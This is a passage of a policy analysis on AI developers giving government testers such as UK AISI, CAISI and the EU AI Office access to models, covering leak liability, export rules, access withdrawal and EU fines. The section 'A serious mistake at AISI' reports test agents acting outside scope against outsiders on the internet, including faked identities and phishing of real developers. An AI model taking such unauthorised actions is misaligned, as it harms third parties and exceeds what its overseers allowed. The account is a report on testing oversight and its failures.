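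A developer with permission could still be liable if it helped with the later transfer, knew that one was about to happen, or ignored a condition of its licence. For example, if the licence allowed only British and American staff to see the file, showing it to a French researcher at AISI might break the licence. The developer would therefore need to know who was on the team, which would be difficult under AISI's early arrangement, when companies did not ask individual testers to identify themselves.

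A developer that sent more controlled material after a leak would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to expect another leak. The Commerce Department could also refuse further licences. In practice, export law might then force the developer to withdraw access.

### A serious mistake at AISI

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against outsiders on the open internet. The incident is the best public evidence of how developers react when a government tester makes a serious mistake.

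AISI named the models when it disclosed the incident on 4 August. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no real-world harm from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

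AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it normally did in cyber tests. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

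Anthropic had some reason to be annoyed. AISI had chosen the test conditions, but The Record's headline, *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, named Anthropic. AISI's technical report also described the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refusing to continue at one point. There is no public sign that Anthropic objected to any of this.

Anthropic responded in a friendly way, saying it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more about the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic also called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. The magazine quotes OpenAI as saying that AISI's tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".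 OpenAI's view of AISI's conduct is less clear, because Axios connects the same words to a separate incident at Irregular, a private testing firm.

As far as is known, neither company stopped working with AISI over the incident. In the following weeks AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic analysed the Mythos 5 transcripts itself and published its findings on 23 October, the same day AISI published its follow-up.

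This may be a poor guide to how they would react to a leak. Both companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so neither was well placed to criticise AISI. The agents' targets were also outsiders. If AISI had given Anthropic's filter design to a competitor, Anthropic would have suffered the loss and would not have shared the blame.

AISI promised changes before either company had withdrawn anything. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Record reports that AISI had also begun searching about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by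 METR.

Nobody appears to have sued. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether it had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking, and whether anyone affected was considering legal action. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer. A developer sued by an affected person would want AISI to cover the cost, which would probably require an indemnity in the developer's agreement with AISI. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures in testing.

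### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1.

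Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. Stan reports that the company's announcement said only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access. This suggests that the government had some influence, but how much is unclear.

On 24 September, Politico revealed the White House's request to keep new models from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either the government had already checked GPT-6 Astra when AISI tested it, or it had not applied the policy to that model.

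*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and the date of the original request does not seem to be public. Unlike the June order, the request does not appear to have been legally binding, so Anthropic could probably have refused, although it had recently seen what the Commerce Department could do.

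Commentators suggested other reasons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and the lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. AISI had disclosed its own incident four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, but none of the reporting links that incident to the decision on access. The official's stated reasons, that the companies were American and that US systems had to be secure first, would apply even to a foreign tester with a perfect record.

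The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to The Telegraph. Butcher says the change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

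### Does the wish for future access keep testers careful?

Britain's behaviour in 2026 shows how much it values access. Its government lobbied Washington in June and again in the autumn. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office did not criticise the company and said that AISI continued to work closely with it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", but that reliance is reassuring for a developer worried about its secrets.

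The threat of losing access deters misuse more strongly when the developer is more likely to find out and the tester expects to receive more models. Suppose AISI is considering using model information in a way the developer has not agreed to, and the developer would refuse all further access if it discovered this. The table uses invented figures to show how many future models AISI could expect to lose access to.

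| Chance that the developer finds out | AISI expects ten more models | AISI expects two more models |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as when a document appears online | 9 | 1.8 |
| 10%, as when another agency quietly uses test results | 1 | 0.2 |

The threat of withdrawing access hardly matters when the chance of discovery is 10% and two more models are expected. Washington's interventions may have weakened the threat, because British officials have less to gain from protecting a developer's trust if they think the White House could end their access next year whatever they do. McBride has said that a British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". If officials came to agree, the right-hand column would describe their position better.

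The threat to withdraw also has to be believable. A developer that leaves AISI loses a capable tester. AISI says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". AISI has an interest in saying so, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also thinks it has more capacity than CAISI. If one developer leaves, AISI can keep testing other companies' models. The Cabinet Office made this point in September by mentioning its test of GPT-6 Astra.

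The threat of losing access deters individual officials least, because an official who sells the filter document keeps the money while AISI loses access to the next model. The threat may still help indirectly, because AISI can respond by limiting who sees the document. But it did not prevent AISI's mistakes in July. AISI admitted that it had judged the risks of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

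After a single large loss, withdrawing may even make things worse. AISI would still have the developer's other documents and its own reports, and would have less reason to do the developer favours. A developer might get more by suspending access and saying what would restore it, for example:

- AISI returns or deletes the material it still holds.
- An independent investigator finds out how the leak happened and shares the findings with the developer.
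- The Cabinet Office pays for a replacement filter.
- AISI fixes the weakness before testing resumes.

The developer can also refuse only part of what AISI wants. It could keep offering black-box access but withhold safeguard documents, or give access only once a model is public. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had partial access to Anthropic's models. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web.

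Withholding a model from foreign testers does not make it safe from theft. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, who has since left AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A developer that refuses a foreign tester on security grounds should be sure that the tester's security is weaker than its own.

### When refusing has a price

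A developer can hardly threaten to withdraw the EU AI Office's access to its models, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access for an evaluation. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of that turnover, or €600 million.

The lost lead in the earlier worked example came to £7.2 million, so a developer facing the maximum fine would be foolish to refuse the AI Office to protect a similar filter document. Refusing might make financial sense if the Commission wanted a copy of the weights and the developer had good reason to doubt that the copy would be kept secure. Even then, challenging the demand in court in Luxembourg and asking for its suspension would be safer than ignoring it.

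The Commission might not impose the maximum. It must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. A well-documented earlier leak should help the developer argue for a lower fine, though it would not obviously excuse the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

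A developer that refuses CAISI faces no such fine, because CAISI's testing is voluntary. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June export order. To settle the dispute over that order, Anthropic agreed to the guardrails and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Before withdrawing from CAISI over a leak, an American developer would have to consider what else the department might do. The threat to withdraw is therefore probably weaker against a developer's own government than against AISI, which counts against the view that testing at home is safer.

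If the Commerce Department repeated its June order while the AI Office was demanding access, a developer could not obey both. It could argue that it had not refused the AI Office intentionally or negligently, because American law left it no choice. The Commission might reply that a company selling a model in Europe has to meet European conditions. No court appears to have decided the point. The developer could take the model off the European market, but it would lose those sales and might still be fined for having already refused.
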